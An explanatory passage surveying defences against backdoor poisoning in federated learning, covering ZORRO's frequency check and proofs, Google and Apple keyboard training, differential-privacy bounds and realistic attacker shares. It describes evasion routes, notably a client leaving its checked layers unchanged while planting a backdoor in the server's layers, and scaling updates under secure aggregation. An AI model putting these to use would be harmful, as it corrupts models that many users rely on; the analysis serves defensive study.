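The private version of FLAME splits each client's information between two servers. If numbers wrap round at 100, a client with the value 7 could send 52 to one server and 55 to the other. The shares add up to 107, which wraps round to 7, but each share alone looks random.

Adding shared values takes little work because each server adds its own shares. Multiplying them requires the servers to exchange messages or prepare extra random numbers, and a cosine similarity takes one multiplication per weight. FLAME compares every pair of clients, so ten clients require 45 comparisons and 5,000 clients require about 12.5 million. With a million weights in the model, 5,000 clients would require about 12.5 trillion multiplications per round. Running these comparisons on shared values may suit a small group of hospitals, but it looks impractical for thousands of phones.

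### Proofs from clients

Clients can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their updates pass a check without revealing the updates. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-server system for Apple in which phones attach such proofs to their contributions. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient way to verify that a hidden update's norm is within a set limit, which makes norm clipping enforceable again.

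*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger et al., 2025) applies the idea to a frequency-based check for split learning, in which each client trains only the first and last layers of a network and the server trains the middle ones. Clients take turns, and each passes its layers to the next.

In ZORRO, a client receives three earlier versions of a set of model layers and trains a fourth. It scores each version by taking the discrete cosine transform of the update that produced it, keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies, and summing the absolute values of their coefficients. It then divides the oldest version's score by 0.7 and multiplies the newest version's by 0.7, which favours recent training. The client drops the version with the highest score, and the next client continues from the one with the lowest.

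Suppose the scores from oldest to newest are 10, 9, 11 and 12. After the adjustment they are 14.3, 9, 11 and 8.4, so the client drops the oldest version and the next client continues from the newest. If the newest version contained a backdoor and scored 30, its adjusted score would be 21 and the client would drop it.

Proving a full DCT would be slow. For a million weights in a 1,000-by-1,000 grid $M$, the transform is $D = CMC^{\top}$, where $C$ is the matrix of cosine waves, and computing it directly takes about two billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random vector $r$ and checks that

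$$D\,r = C\,(M\,(C^{\top} r))$$

This takes only about four million multiplications. A wrong $D$ can pass by luck, but repeating the check with new random vectors soon makes that very unlikely.

On CIFAR-10, with two of ten clients malicious, ZORRO reduced the attack success rate from 93.3% to 4.5%, compared with 3.7% for a model that was never attacked. Clean accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.6% without an attack. On MNIST, the average success rate was 37%, even though ZORRO removed every poisoned version. The team traced this to one of three runs and showed that clean MNIST models tend to give every image with the white rectangle the same label. If that label is also the attacker's target, the measured success rate is 100% even without a backdoor.

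The results suggest that ZORRO mainly detects large updates. The defence worked just as well with ordinary length in place of the sum of absolute values, with an attack success rate of 2.7% compared with 3.2%. With cosine distance, which ignores length, the attack success rate was 80.4%, the same as with no defence. The experiments did not include a version without the DCT.

The ZORRO paper tested an attacker who tried to hide the backdoor's frequencies, but all four reported measures matched those for the ordinary attack to two decimal places. The disguise may have had no effect on training. The same could also have happened in the similar test of FreqFed, a defence that shares several authors with ZORRO.

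The proof shows that a client ran the check correctly, but the client's model could still contain a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 network, the client's layers contain about 15,000 of the 11 million weights. A malicious client could leave these layers unchanged, which would give it a score of zero, while sending the server training signals that plant the backdoor in the middle layers. The reported experiments include no such attack, but Sheybani and colleagues say that a server could add its own check of the middle layers.

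The proof reportedly takes less than ten seconds for a million client-side weights and uses less than 200 megabytes of traffic for up to ten million. But the reported time comes from a large server running up to 100 parallel threads, so a phone could take much longer. The proof also needed up to 943 megabytes of memory.

A client could prove that its own update is small at certain frequencies. Proving that it passes FreqFed's check would be much harder, because the check compares each client with all the others, whose models the client can't see.

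### What Google and Apple disclose

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), on Google's phone keyboard, is the clearest public account of an operator's practice. Each training round includes hundreds to thousands of phones. Google's service "does not log or grant access to unaggregated model updates" and combines them immediately. Google uses secure aggregation for only some models. For the others, the server's software briefly handles individual updates, so it could filter them automatically, but the paper describes no such filter.

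The service checks that updates come from genuine devices, which makes it harder to run many fake clients but wouldn't stop someone from typing poisoned text on a real phone. It also discards network addresses and other connection data before combining the updates. Defences such as FoolsGold and FedDAB, which need each client's history, would therefore not work unless Google changed its privacy rules. Engineers can still test the combined model after each round.

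*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Google was using differential privacy to train all of its keyboard's production language models that learn from user data. Google chose this method for its privacy guarantee, but the method resembles the combination of clipping and noise that researchers test as a defense against backdoors.

Under differential privacy, one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports $\varepsilon$ values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than thirty keyboard models. A single client could make a working backdoor at most 2.7 times as likely at 0.994, but up to about 880,000 times as likely at 13.69, which is no protection in practice. Even at 0.994, ten colluding clients could reach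 a factor of about 21,000. These are worst-case limits, and the real influence is probably much smaller. They also apply to a malicious client only if the system enforces clipping and limits how often each client takes part.

Apple published similar settings in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025), which simulated training a model that chooses which app should handle a spoken request. The simulation used an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and limited each update to a length of 0.1, and 5,000 to 10,000 devices per round worked well. With 5,000 per round, one device can shift the average update by about 0.1/5,000, or 0.00002.

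Talwar and colleagues, also at Apple, name model poisoning by malicious devices as a risk. To protect against it, they propose device authentication and proofs that contributions are valid, but not comparisons between updates. Neither company appears to have publicly described a backdoor filter that it runs on individual updates, though either may be keeping one secret.

### How many clients an attacker could control

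*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers were assuming far too many malicious clients. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. The paper proposed realistic limits of 0.1% of clients for attackers who only poison data and 0.01% for those who alter updates, which requires breaking into the device. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions with experts, not from measurements of real attacks.

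The table compares these shares with the 10% to 49% common in simulations. It assumes a billion phones, with 5,000 taking part in each of 500 rounds. The last column adds up the attackers' share of each round's average, so a value of 1 means they moved the model by one full update in total.

| Malicious share | Phones controlled | Malicious updates per round | Total weight over 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
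| 0.01% | 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 100 million | 500 | 50 |
| 49% | 490 million | 2,450 | 245 |

If attackers controlled 0.01% of devices and didn't scale up their updates, they would move the model by only a twentieth of one update over the whole of training. Even this share would cost $2.5 million for the devices alone, at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate.

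Having few malicious clients protects a model only if something limits the length of updates. With secure aggregation and no check on length, one client could multiply its update by thousands and the server wouldn't know which client had done it. In the team's own tests with plain averaging, attackers making up 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4% by altering their updates. Simple defences such as norm clipping kept the drop in accuracy below one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

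These experiments covered attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, which may need fewer clients because they affect only certain inputs. An attacker could also concentrate on a small group of users, because Google trains separate keyboard models for languages such as Norwegian. Ten thousand phones are 0.001% of a billion, but they would be 1% of a language group with a million phones.

A larger share of malicious clients is more plausible when the clients are organisations, since one dishonest hospital in a group of ten makes up 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. Members would also know who had taken part, which could deter a member from attacking but not an outsider who breaks into a member's system.

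Later backdoor papers, including *FreqFed*, *BackFed* and *Hammer and Anvil*, have mostly kept the larger shares of compromised clients. Such tests are useful for finding the point at which a defence fails, but they don't show how likely an attack on a billion phones is to succeed.

### Reported incidents

There is no well-known public case of a client planting a backdoor in a deployed federated system. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor barely changes accuracy on clean inputs and usually only the attacker knows the trigger. An operator that discards individual updates can't check later which client sent a malicious one, and an operator that did find a backdoor might not announce it.

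Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular system has been backdoored, and that the public would hear about only one such case in twenty. If no report appears, their estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

It is also possible that few people have tried. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly, by stealing login details or committing bank fraud.
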